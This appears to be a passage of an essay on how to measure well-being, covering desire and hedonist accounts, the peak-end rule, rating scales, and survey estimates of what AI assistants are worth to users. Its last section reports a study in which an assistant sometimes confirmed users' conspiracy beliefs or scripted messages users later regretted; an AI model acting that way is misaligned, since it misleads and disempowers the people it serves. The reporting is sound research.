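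Heathwood proposes a simpler rule, the concurrence requirement, under which getting something benefits a person only if they want it while they have it. The benefit depends on how strongly and for how long they want it during that time, not on how long they wanted it beforehand. By this rule, the man is better off with easy listening at his party, and the other man is better off with poetry.

The requirement also gives a coherent total for Leo. Suppose he wants the tattoo with a strength of 6 for the first ten years he has it, and for the next ten wants to be rid of it with a strength of 4:

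(10 × 6) − (10 × 4) = 60 − 40 = +20

If he had turned against it after only six years, the total would have been (6 × 6) − (14 × 4) = 36 − 56 = −20. Each year counts by the attitude Leo has in that year, so neither his younger nor his older self overrides the other. The same requirement applies to the other cases in the table. The gadget does not benefit its owner once he has lost interest. The recruit's new discipline starts to benefit him when he starts to value it. Not joining a band was bad for the physicist only while she still wanted to join one.

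Forrester defends concurrence against several rivals. On one, we benefit for as long as we have the thing, whether or not we still want it. On a second, we benefit at the times when we want it, even if we get it later. On a third, we start to benefit once we have both wanted the thing and got it, and we continue until we neither want it nor have it. Forrester's main objection to the first and third is that the size of a benefit should match the strength of the desire at that time. If he became an astronaut now, having wanted to only as a child, his desire would have zero strength, so the benefit should be zero too. Against the second, he imagines someone who gets what he wants just as he stops wanting it, then starts wanting what he has just lost, and who would not be comforted to hear that he had been benefiting all along.

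The drawback of concurrence becomes clear when people regret something that is already over. R. M. Hare accepted a strict version of the rule, which counts only people's present desires about the present and their future desires about what is happening when they have them. Mira's wish that she had written the letter herself therefore does not count, because the letter is in the past. Leo's regret counts only because he still has the tattoo. Heathwood admits that this may leave out too much. If he skips the skydive and regrets it for years, perhaps it would have been better for him to force himself out of the plane. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* likewise treats desires about the past and the future as the unclear cases.

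A desire theorist could count desires about the past but ignore desires about the future. Heathwood suggests a reason for this odd combination. We can already know that a desire about the past was satisfied, but we can't yet experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future. However, this view gives long regrets a lot of weight. Suppose a man's fear of jumping has a strength of 8 and lasts one day, while his regret at not jumping has a strength of 1 and lasts ten years. Multiplying strength by days, the regret outweighs the fear by 3,650 to 8. It seems unlikely that a mild wish about one afternoon could matter that much, particularly if he hardly ever thinks about it.

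Concurrence also doesn't solve the problem of adaptation. Someone in the desire machine wants everything they have while they have it, and so meets the requirement. The requirement answers Brandt's objection by judging each period of life by the desires the person has during it, so it provides no basis for criticising those desires.

### Giving weight to earlier and later selves

Pettigrew became interested in these questions while trying for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He had watched friends become parents and come to value time with their children more than time with their friends, and he expected that he might change in the same way. He proposes thinking of a person as something like a corporation whose members are their past, present and future selves. The present self runs the corporation and should choose on behalf of all of them, using a weighted average of their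 values.

Suppose an outcome is worth +6 to a person's earlier self and −4 to their later self. At equal weights, its overall value is:

(0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × −4) = 3 − 2 = +1

If the earlier self has a weight of 0.3 and the later self 0.7, it is:

(0.3 × 6) + (0.7 × −4) = 1.8 − 2.8 = −1

The result changes sign when the later self's weight passes 0.6. Each self's attitude is the same in both calculations, so only the weights determine whether the outcome was good overall. The two results are also Leo's yearly averages under the concurrence requirement, which in effect weights each self by how long it lasts. His total over twenty years was +20 when he liked the tattoo for half of them, and −20 when he liked it for only six, or 0.3 of the time.

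Pettigrew sets the weights differently. Another self counts for more if your present self has benefited from its sacrifices, if you share memories, beliefs and other mental states with it, and if you share its values. In his example, Fernando can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that when he retires he will want his children to have the money instead. The more the retired Fernando's values differ from his present ones, the less they count, so the retired Fernando can't overrule his younger self just by having a stronger desire for his children to get the money.

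It can still be right to choose what a future self would prefer, even if that self has very different values. Aneri is choosing between a job in conservation and one in the police, where she would probably come to value conformity more. Suppose the conservation job is worth 6 by either set of values, and the police job is worth 2 by her present values but 18 by the ones she would acquire. She should then join the police only if her future values get more than a quarter of the total weight. At exactly a quarter, the police job is worth (0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 18) = 6, the same as the conservation job.

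This approach gives a self less weight the further the person's values have moved, whether or not they have improved. That offers some protection against manipulation, because a self whose values a company had remade would count for less, but it would also discount a self who had grown much wiser.

Pettigrew is also asking how people should choose, rather than what benefits them, and the values that go into his theory can include concern for charities and other people. When used to measure welfare, the theory can give different answers on different dates. Suppose each self gives itself a weight of 0.7. The earlier self then values the outcome at (0.7 × 6) − (0.3 × 4) = +3, and the later self at −1. That may be acceptable in a guide to decisions, since people have to decide at a particular time. But a researcher asking whether the outcome benefited the person needs one answer, and so has to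 choose the weights on other grounds.

### Regret as a feeling

For hedonists, a pleasure benefits someone when they feel it, and nothing they think later can change how it felt, so hedonists don't have to decide whose verdict counts. Leo's pride in the tattoo counts in its favour, and his embarrassment on the beach counts against it. If he calmly judges at forty that the tattoo was a mistake, but the thought never bothers him, the judgement does him no harm. Such regret is possible on Harman's account because she treats regret and gladness as preferences, not feelings.

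The man who ordered the gadget may have benefited if he enjoyed looking forward to it, even though he was indifferent when it arrived. The recruit's first months were as bad as they felt, even if he later values what he learned from them. The pride he now takes in his discipline is still a real gain. For the woman who never joined a band, a hedonist would add up her disappointment, her later relief and her enjoyment of physics, and compare the total with how life on tour would have felt. Her relief is weak evidence of how touring would have felt, because she has never done it.

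This approach has the advantage of giving the same answer over time. Parfit describes a patient who might have a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday he would choose Sunday's. But if he wakes on Sunday unable to remember whether he has had an operation, he will hope he had the more painful one the day before, because then it would be over. If Saturday's operation involves 10 units of pain and Sunday's involves 6, Sunday's is better for him by 4, whatever he hopes when he wakes. Harman thinks the patient's hope is reasonable, but a hedonist can agree and still deny that it shows which operation was better for him.

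A hedonist can still treat regret as evidence. If Leo says he regrets the tattoo because it made him miserable every summer, his regret is evidence of that misery, provided he remembers those summers correctly. But once we have counted the misery, also counting his regret as a judgment against the tattoo would count the misery twice. The regret then counts only as an unpleasant feeling in its own right.

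Mira's regret took only 1 point off her total. She might object that she is troubled by having given her brother someone else's words, not by the feeling itself. The hedonist has to reply that this did her no harm beyond the feeling, so a pill that ended her regret would also end the harm. The concurrence requirement has the same implication, since someone who no longer minds what happened has no frustrated desire about it. If something bad for Mira would remain after she took the pill, her welfare must depend on something other than what she feels and wants at each moment.

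## What momentary reports and remembered verdicts each record

Economists use "utility" for what records such as Mira's choice and her mood ratings measure, but Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) point out in *Back to Bentham?* that the word has had more than one meaning. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word, is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels. Remembered utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the person later judges it to have been. In one of the paper's examples, a man with severe amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, although the one that shocks him has much lower experienced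 utility.

Economists studied only choices because they thought nobody could measure feelings, and because they assumed that people who wanted to feel good would choose whatever made them feel best. The toasters are a counterexample to the assumption about choice. The man surely wants to avoid shocks, so his choices are a poor guide to what is good for him on the desire account as well as the hedonist one.

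Mira can correctly remember the evening as pleasant and still wish she had written the letter herself, so her regret is not remembered utility in this sense. She could report either the memory or the regret if asked a vague question like "How was it?"

### Adding up the moments

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continually record the height of a person's pleasure as a curve. The person's happiness between two dates would be the area between the curve and the zero line. In modern notation, if u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t:

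total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

This is the hedonist's sum of intensity times duration, for feelings that change from moment to moment. Kahneman and colleagues worked out the assumptions it requires. One is that adding a neutral period to an episode leaves its total unchanged. Another is that making any moment feel better never makes the whole worse. The most demanding is separability, which means that replacing one stretch of an episode with a better one improves the whole, whatever came before or after.

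These assumptions alone don't allow us to add up the numbers people report. They imply only that the reports can be rescaled, with neutral still at zero, so that their sums give the right ranking. Suppose someone rates one pain at 8 and another at 4. If the points on the scale are equally spaced, a minute of the stronger pain is as bad as two minutes of the weaker. But if the stronger pain is three times as bad, a minute of it is as bad as three minutes of the weaker. To add up the raw numbers, we must also assume that a one-point difference means the same everywhere on the scale.

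The neutral point matters most when episodes differ in length. Suppose we compare two hours at 4 with six hours at 2, and the rest of the day is neutral either way. If neutral is 0, the totals are 8 and 12, so the longer episode is better. But if the person feels neutral at 1.5, the totals are 2 × 2.5 = 5 and 6 × 0.5 = 3, so the shorter episode is better. When researchers compare two groups over the same four weeks, an error in the neutral point cancels out if it is the same in both groups.

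Kahneman and colleagues think people can reliably identify neutral, and they draw a comparison with temperature. If you put one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The same neutral feeling then occurs at two different temperatures. It is less clear that mood works like this. Someone who has been low for a year might come to call a mildly unpleasant afternoon neutral, and we couldn't tell from the rating whether the feeling or their use of the word had changed.

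The rule also implies that order makes no difference. Only the time spent at each level counts, so a life that begins badly and ends well has the same total as one with the same moments in reverse. One objection is that what we enjoy depends on what came before. A strenuous walk is more appealing after a morning at a computer than after a morning of tennis. The paper answers that the ratings should already include such effects, because the tennis player will enjoy the walk less. This answer doesn't address the view that an improving life is better than a declining one even when the moments are equally pleasant. Anyone who holds that view has to reject separability, and therefore the claim that total pleasure determines how good a life is.

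The paper's rule applies where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant standard, as it plausibly is for a painful medical procedure. The paper does not claim that pleasure is all that matters.

### How researchers collect the moments

Edgeworth's machine doesn't exist, so researchers sample people's feelings instead. In experience sampling, a device prompts people at intervals, usually at random times, to report what they are doing and how they feel. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, used the method to collect 131,575 reports from 1,889 people in Germany and Poland. After filling in a background questionnaire, participants received four or five prompts a day for four weeks, most of them at random times. At each prompt, they rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that they felt happy. The researchers averaged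 each person's ratings and, at the end of the study, asked everyone to judge their happiness in retrospect.

This is a lot to ask of people, and the researchers offered various combinations of money, course credit and prize draws. Even so, participants in the four samples answered on average only about 44% to 67% of the prompts they could have received. If they skipped prompts when they were busiest or most upset, the averages would be wrong. In two of the samples, all the prompts came between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., so they would have missed Mira's evening with the assistant. Those two samples also asked about the last activity or conversation in the past hour, so the answers relied slightly on memory.

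Prompts can also interfere with what they measure. According to *Hedonism Reconsidered*, people may get irritated by repeated questions, answer without thinking, or lose an enjoyable absorption in what they were doing. They may also rate the present moment by comparing it with others, which relies on memory. In short experiments, giving ratings along the way had little or no effect on how people later judged the whole episode, but four weeks of prompts might have more effect.

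The day reconstruction method avoids the interruptions. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and note roughly when each began and ended. They record what they were doing and who was with them, and rate how they felt in each episode. The researcher weights each rating by the length of the episode. If someone spends nine hours at work feeling 1 and one hour at dinner feeling 5, the weighted average is (9 × 1 + 1 × 5) ÷ 10 = 1.4, whereas the unweighted average is 3. Plant estimates that the method takes about 40 minutes, compared with 30 seconds or less for a question about life satisfaction. It still relies on memory, but only of the previous day, and it asks about particular events instead of the day as a whole.

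### The peak-end rule

If people could accurately add up how they felt from moment to moment, researchers could ask them afterwards instead of collecting momentary reports. A series of experiments in the 1990s suggested that people judge past experiences quite differently.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed people short film clips, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some unpleasant (an amputation). Each clip had two versions, one about 45 seconds long and the other about two minutes. Viewers moved a knob to show how they felt as they watched, then gave an overall rating. The average of their ratings at the most intense moment and the final moment predicted the overall ratings well, with correlations of 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. After allowing for that average, the length of the clip made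 almost no difference to the overall rating. Psychologists call these two findings the peak-end rule and duration neglect.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested a strange implication of the rule with cold water. In the short trial, participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. Half did the short trial first. Participants later had to choose which trial to repeat.

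Of the 32 participants in the main experiment, 22 (69%) chose the long one. For 21 participants, pain had fallen clearly during the extra 30 seconds, on average from 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale that went up to 14, and 17 of these chose the long trial. Only five of the other eleven did. We can see why the two ways of scoring disagree if we suppose, for simplicity, that pain stayed at 8.5 for the first minute and then fell steadily:

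| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (level × seconds) | 60 × 8.5 = 510 | 510 + (30 × 6.45) = 703.5 |
| Average of peak and end | (8.5 + 8.5) ÷ 2 = 8.5 | (8.5 + 4.4) ÷ 2 = 6.45 |

The long trial contains everything in the short one plus another half-minute of pain. Its total pain is 38% higher, but its peak-end score is 24% lower.

The participants' choice of the long trial looks like a mistake by their own standards rather than a preference for more pain. They seem to have chosen by asking which memory they disliked less. They pulled their hands out as soon as they could, and most of them knew which trial had lasted longer. In related experiments, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short episode side by side almost always chose the short one. However, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) mention in *What to Do on Spring Break?* that participants in the cold-water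 study still leaned towards the long trial after the researchers had explained the difference. Perhaps some of them cared about having the less unpleasant memory, or perhaps the memory persuaded them more than the explanation did.

The researchers also looked for the same pattern in medicine. In a Toronto hospital, patients having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube) reported their discomfort every 60 seconds. The procedure lasted 23 minutes on average, but its length varied widely. Patients' later ratings of the total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of peak and end discomfort, and of only 0.03 with duration.

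Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to make patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant. They randomly assigned 682 patients to the normal procedure or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument at rest for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. Patients didn't know which version they had. Those who had the longer version reported less pain in the last three minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9). When ranking the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant experiences, 8.3% of them put it last, compared with 14.0% of patients who had the normal procedure.

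It is less certain that this changed what patients did. Over about five years, 53% of those who had the longer version came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and what the doctors had found. The trial also gives the peak-end rule weaker support than people often suppose. Average pain during the procedure correlated more strongly with remembered discomfort (0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or pain in the final minutes (0.33) did when taken separately.

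Adding up moments gives a clear answer only once we have decided which moments to include. Suppose the gentler ending did bring some patients back for another examination. A hedonist who looked only at the procedure would call the extra minutes a small harm, but one who looked at the patient's whole life might call them a large benefit if the next examination caught a cancer early.

### How well the rule has held up

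Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from this literature. The peak-end score had a correlation of 0.58 with people's later evaluations, and duration had essentially no effect, which supports both findings. But the simple average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as peaks and ends did. It is therefore hard to tell how much people rely on peaks and ends, since someone with a high average will usually have high peaks and good endings too.

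Scharbert and colleagues therefore asked whether peaks and ends added anything beyond a person's average over the four weeks. They did in 10 of 18 tests, but the additions were small and depended on the question. When people rated how happy they were "in general", the average of their momentary reports explained 46% of the variation between them, and adding the best and last moments raised this to 48%. When people estimated the average of the answers they had given, the best and last single moments made no detectable difference, but their best day and best week did.

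People also remembered being both happier and more anxious than they had reported at the time. Students in the study by Wirtz and colleagues likewise remembered their holidays as both more pleasant and more unpleasant than they had been. This is probably because people forget the long neutral stretches, such as waiting for a bus. Consistent with this explanation, Levine reports in *Predicted and Remembered Emotion* that people remember the intensity of an emotion more accurately than their overall emotional response.

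For most purposes, a remembered verdict is a moderately good estimate of how someone felt on average, but a much worse estimate of the total, because it barely reflects how long the experience lasted. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest an easy improvement, which is to ask people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then multiply the two.

### Memory, prediction and choice

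Even an inaccurate memory can shape what people do next. Wirtz and colleagues followed 41 American students through their spring break. The students predicted how much they would enjoy it, carried a handheld computer that prompted them seven times a day to report on their experience, and recalled the holiday afterwards. About five weeks after the break, they rated on a seven-point scale whether they would take the same holiday again. Students who had enjoyed themselves more at the time were keener to repeat it. But once the researchers controlled for how students remembered the holiday, neither their predictions nor their reports at the time directly predicted the wish to go again. This is surprising for the reports made at the time, because their average drew on dozens of responses and was much more reliable. The study was small, however, and it measured only whether students wanted to repeat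 the holiday, not whether they did.

If people repeat what they remember enjoying, errors in memory can affect what they choose again. People can also choose a less happy option without making a mistake, because they want things other than happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) separated these possibilities by asking people which option would make them happier and which they would choose. One scenario offered a job paying $80,000 with reasonable hours, or one paying $140,000 with odd hours and about an hour and a half less sleep each night.

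People's choices matched their predictions of which option would make them happier about 83% of the time. The mismatches can't all be careless errors, because they followed a pattern. At a given level of predicted happiness, people tended to choose the option they thought would give them more sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status. The choices were hypothetical, and people might predict their happiness wrongly. But someone who says they would take a job that they expect to make them less happy is distinguishing between what they would choose and what would make them happy.

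Desire theorists will say that these people were choosing what was better for them, since purpose and control are among the things they want. Hedonists can reply that people often choose something other than their own good. That reply is convincing for the family's happiness, which a parent might put above their own, but less so for a sense of purpose, which people usually want for themselves. The 83% is also weaker support than it seems for using happiness as a stand-in for preference, because the other 17% probably includes many of the decisions people find hardest.

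### What a remembered verdict can add

In the experiments with cold water and colonoscopies, people were asked how bad something had felt. A later verdict on that can be wrong, because there was a fact at the time about how it felt. Other verdicts are about whether an experience was worthwhile, not how it felt. A woman who spent four miserable years on a doctorate may remember the misery perfectly and still judge that the years were worth it, because of what she discovered and the career that followed. Her momentary ratings from those years couldn't show that she is wrong, because she gave them before she knew whether the research would succeed.

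Plant describes the opposite case. A man enjoyed his hard-partying student days, got what he wanted from them and was very satisfied with his life at the time. In old age, having become rather puritanical, he concludes that his life was going badly then. Some philosophers would let this later judgment change how well his life counts as having gone in those years, but hedonism and the concurrence requirement both rule that out. Unlike the woman with the doctorate, he has learned nothing new about what the years led to.

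Even the weight people give to peaks may sometimes be reasonable. Scharbert and colleagues suggest that people can learn more about themselves from rare, intense experiences than from many ordinary ones, and that recent experience shows where their lives are heading. They argue that momentary and retrospective reports measure different things and that neither is better in general. This seems right for understanding how someone sees their life or what they will do next, but ignoring duration is still an error when measuring how much pain they were in.

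Remembering is also an experience. If someone enjoys showing safari photographs to friends, a hedonist should count that enjoyment as part of the safari's benefit. But such pleasures may not add much. According to *Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017), people value experiences partly for the memories, but overestimate how often they will look back on them. They keep wanting to reminisce, but the experience comes to mind less and less.

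### Whether people use rating scales alike

All these measures except choice rely on people putting numbers on their feelings or their lives, and one person's 7 might be another's 5. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin gave some evidence that people share a scale, at least for pain. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated the discomfort every minute instead of asking the patient. The average of the peak and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings, which would be surprising if each patient used the scale in their own way. But observers judge by groans and grimaces. If a stoical patient both grimaces less and reports lower numbers for the same pain, the observer and the patient will agree, but both ratings will be too low.

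A more recent dispute concerns the spacing of the answers. Suppose that in one town half the people say they are "not too happy" and half "very happy", while everyone in another town says "pretty happy". If we score the answers 1, 2 and 3, both towns average 2. But the divided town moves ahead with an average of 3 if "very happy" should count as 5, and falls behind with an average of 0 if "not too happy" should count as −3. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) showed that similar rescaling could reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research.

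Satisfaction ratings do seem to measure something, since they predict what people do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used surveys that followed people in three countries over several decades. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it, and the relationship was nearly linear. If the gap in satisfaction between 3 and 4 were much larger than the gap between 7 and 8, we would expect a sharp bend in the line. The result supports the view that points on the scale are roughly equally spaced, but only if the chance of leaving itself rises evenly with dissatisfaction.

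Even if the points on a response scale are equally spaced for the average person, people can differ widely in how they use the scale. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave about 3,350 people calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. The answers differed substantially, and the differences were related to age, education and other characteristics. Correcting for them changed some standard findings about well-being but not others.

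Differences in how people use a rating scale matter more in some comparisons than in others. If Mira always rates herself two points higher than her brother would for the same feeling, the difference cancels out when we compare her own ratings before and after an event. Such differences also average out between large randomly assigned groups. Random assignment doesn't help if the thing under study changes how people use the scale. Someone who recovers from a long depression may realise what a good day is like and stop calling mediocre days a 7. Their ratings would then understate the improvement.

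Better scales would make each measure more precise, but we would still have to choose which one to use. The theories agree about the cold water. The long trial was worse for the participants on the experience account because it hurt for longer, and worse on a desire account with the concurrence requirement because they wanted it to stop for longer, whatever they chose afterwards. The theories disagree about the doctorate. A hedonist will rely on the four years of low ratings, plus any enjoyment that came later, and will treat the woman's verdict as evidence only about how she felt. A desire theorist will ask whether she wanted to make a discovery more than she wanted to be comfortable, and her verdict is some of the best evidence about that.

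## What AI users' choices and ratings say about benefit

To judge whether the assistant benefited Mira, economists usually start with the fact that she chose it. She knows better than any researcher how much an easy evening matters to her, and in choosing she can consider things that nobody would think to put in a questionnaire. If we know the most she would pay for the help, we can express the benefit in money as consumer surplus, the difference between that amount and the price she actually pays. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) argues that changes in consumer surplus are in principle a better and more direct measure of changes in well-being than GDP, especially for digital goods.

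This method fits a desire account that counts people's actual preferences between whole options at the time they choose, rather than adding up separate desires, as the simple version does, or counting what they would want if they were better informed. It can't show whether the concurrence requirement is met, because someone who names a price today for next month is only predicting what she will want then. It also includes desires that Parfit would leave out. For example, a father who uses an assistant mainly to help his son with algebra will name a price that partly reflects the son's good.

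### The price of a month without AI

Most people pay little or nothing for AI assistants, so sales figures are a poor measure of how much users value them. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) therefore surveyed American users in July 2025 and March 2026. Each person answered one yes-or-no question about whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for a month in exchange for a payment picked at random from seven amounts, ranging from $1 to $500. The researchers wanted to estimate users' willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment for which they would give up the tools.

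If Mira refuses $20, we learn only that her price is higher than $20. But because chance decides who gets which offer, the share of people who refuse each amount shows how prices vary across the whole group. The researchers fitted a logit model, a standard S-shaped curve for yes-or-no answers, in which the chance of accepting an offer of p dollars is:

chance of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

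The values of α and β are whatever makes the curve fit the answers best. The median price, m, is the offer that a user is equally likely to accept or refuse, which works out as e^(−α/β). The chance of refusing is then 1 ÷ (1 + (p/m)^β), and the mean price is the area under that curve:

mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ 1 ÷ (1 + (p/m)^β) dp

The area gives the mean because someone whose price is $80 would refuse every offer below $80, and so adds $80 to the group's total.

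In March 2026 the mean price was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025, while the median was about $11.40. A few high prices can pull the mean far above the median. If five users' prices were $1, $4, $11, $100 and $500, the median would be $11 but the mean would be about $123, nearly all of it from two people. Frequent users put the highest prices on the tools. The median for regular users was about $37 higher than for infrequent ones, after adjusting for other differences between them. The median seems to have risen sharply since 2025, but the paper gives two figures for that year, $3.40 in the abstract and $2.27 in parts of the text, so it either tripled or rose fivefold.

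To estimate the total benefit, the researchers multiplied the mean by 115.33 million adult users and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

That is about twelve times the $14.2 billion they cite for consumers' worldwide spending on these tools in 2025. Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate, puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. The average price fell slightly, so the increase since March came from new users.

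### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

The total is much less certain than the median because it depends heavily on the $500 cap. The published mean and median imply that β is about 0.41, so the curve falls very slowly. Almost half of the $124.50 comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500, where the survey made offers only at the two ends. Extending the same curve to $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200 with the same survey answers, and removing the cap would make it infinite.

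Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the cap as conservative, since 12% of people refused even $500. But on a curve with the published mean and median, about 17% would refuse $500. The curve may therefore be too high near the top, which would make the mean too high even with the cap. The median is much less affected, but we can't calculate a total from it.

The offers were also hypothetical. Nobody received $100 or lost access to ChatGPT, and people often answer differently when they have something at stake. The researchers note that this bias probably affected both surveys, which makes the change between them more trustworthy than the level measured in either one.

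Researchers can attach real consequences to people's answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants to bid for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models they had just talked to. The researchers would then pick one model at random and sell the subscription at cost to anyone who had bid at least that much. Under this rule, your best bid is exactly what the subscription is worth to you. If it is worth £3 and you bid £1, you miss a bargain when the cost is £2. If you bid £5, you overpay when the cost is £4.

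*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that about 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. People who value a tool highly have no reason to pay if the free version is good enough, so this finding is consistent with a mean of $124.50. Only 20% to 45% of customers stay with a provider for a year, but many of those who leave may have switched to a rival, so the low retention isn't evidence against AI's benefit.

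Comparing the survey with the card data suggests that people who take online surveys are unusually keen users of AI. About a quarter of the AI users in the survey said they had a paid subscription, which would be roughly 14% of all adults. Employers provided some of those subscriptions, and the two studies define paid services differently, but the gap is large. The researchers took the number of users from an outside source, which corrects for how many people use AI but not for how much they value it.

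Even a perfectly measured price might not match a person's welfare. A nurse who is short of rent might give something up for $50, while a banker who wants it less might refuse $200. Income had little effect on the answers here, so this may not matter much in practice. Habit is more worrying, since Parfit's addict would also demand a large sum to go without the morning injection. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate does not account for "digital addiction" or the loss of expertise.

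### When people pay for what makes them feel worse

Facebook users put a price on keeping their accounts, but felt better after giving them up for a month. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned some users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their subjective well-being (their own reports of how they felt and how their lives were going) improved. Afterwards they used Facebook much less and put a lower price on it.

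A hedonist will conclude that people had been asking for money to give up something that made them feel worse. A desire theorist can reply that they might have wanted to follow the news even if it lowered their spirits. That reply is weaker because the price they asked fell after a month away. If it fell because they found out what life without Facebook was like, the original price rested on a mistake, and a desire account that corrects for ignorance would use the later one. But if it fell because they lost the habit, or lost touch with people they knew on Facebook, the later price just reflects a different preference. The trial can't fully separate these explanations. Researchers have since tested AI assistants in a similar way, and the same difficulty arises there.

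Prices can also mislead when people use something mainly because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with TikTok and Instagram. Their follow-up brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describes the experiment, in which more than 1,000 American college students stated how much they would need to be paid, or would themselves pay, for various four-week deactivations. The students knew that some of these choices could be carried out for real money. On average, current users valued the platforms as follows:

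| Who deactivates for four weeks | Value of TikTok | Value of Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | $55 | $47 |
| The student, while the researchers ask other participants on campus to do the same | $39 | $37 |
| The student and all other participants on campus | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user would want $55 to quit while everyone else stays, but would pay $24 for everyone to quit together. If we value life on a campus where nobody uses TikTok at $0, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24. Being the only one without it is then worth −$79, which is $55 less. The $55 is a benefit by the comparative definition, because each student is better off on TikTok than off it while the others stay. But it doesn't measure whether students are better off because TikTok exists.

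Among Instagram users who wished Instagram didn't exist, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, compared with 40% of TikTok users who wished TikTok didn't exist. The students' answers were not entirely consistent. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some of them wanted a month off rather than a permanent ban. The sample included only students, and some of the researchers have founded a company that arranges collective breaks from social media.

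Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only how much money people would accept to give up AI while everyone else kept it. Some of the $124.50 might therefore reflect a wish not to fall behind others. A student whose classmates all use an assistant for their essays might want $200 to stop alone, yet be willing to pay $20 for the whole class to stop. People who used AI at work did value it more, but we would expect that whether it helps them do their jobs or only helps them keep up with colleagues.

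But a useful product isn't necessarily a trap. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked about Maps, and only 5% of students wished it didn't exist. Most AI users in the March survey used the tools to look things up (83%) or to get practical guidance (55%), which seems closer to using a map than to following friends on Instagram. A trap is more likely where people compete, as in coursework or job applications. To find out how much of the price the trap explains, researchers would have to ask users what they would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone around them to give up AI as well.

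### Ratings given during the conversation

The companies that run AI assistants usually see thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which are much simpler than a price. Developers can use these ratings to train later models. A user can click without giving up anything or comparing the assistant with any alternative. The rating mostly records whether the user liked the answer at the time.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what users of Anthropic's assistant Claude approve of, focusing on conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't their own, or actions that don't fit their values. These concerns resemble Sumner's requirement that people's endorsement of their lives be informed and autonomous. The researchers define values as lasting principles rather than momentary wants, so their standard is stricter than the simple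 desire account.

Transcripts rarely show what someone's lasting values are, so the researchers mostly measured risk. One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. An assistant that confirms a user's belief in a government plot creates a severe risk of distorted beliefs. A user who repeatedly asks whether they are a good person is handing over a value judgement, and one who lets the assistant script every message to a partner is handing over actions. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, although this is not a demanding test with only four levels.

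Severe risks were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. Some users had sent messages drafted by the assistant to partners or relatives and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Mira has a similar complaint about her letter, but these figures would not include her because she never went back to the conversation to say so. Because the figures miss cases like hers, the researchers treat them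 as a probable minimum.

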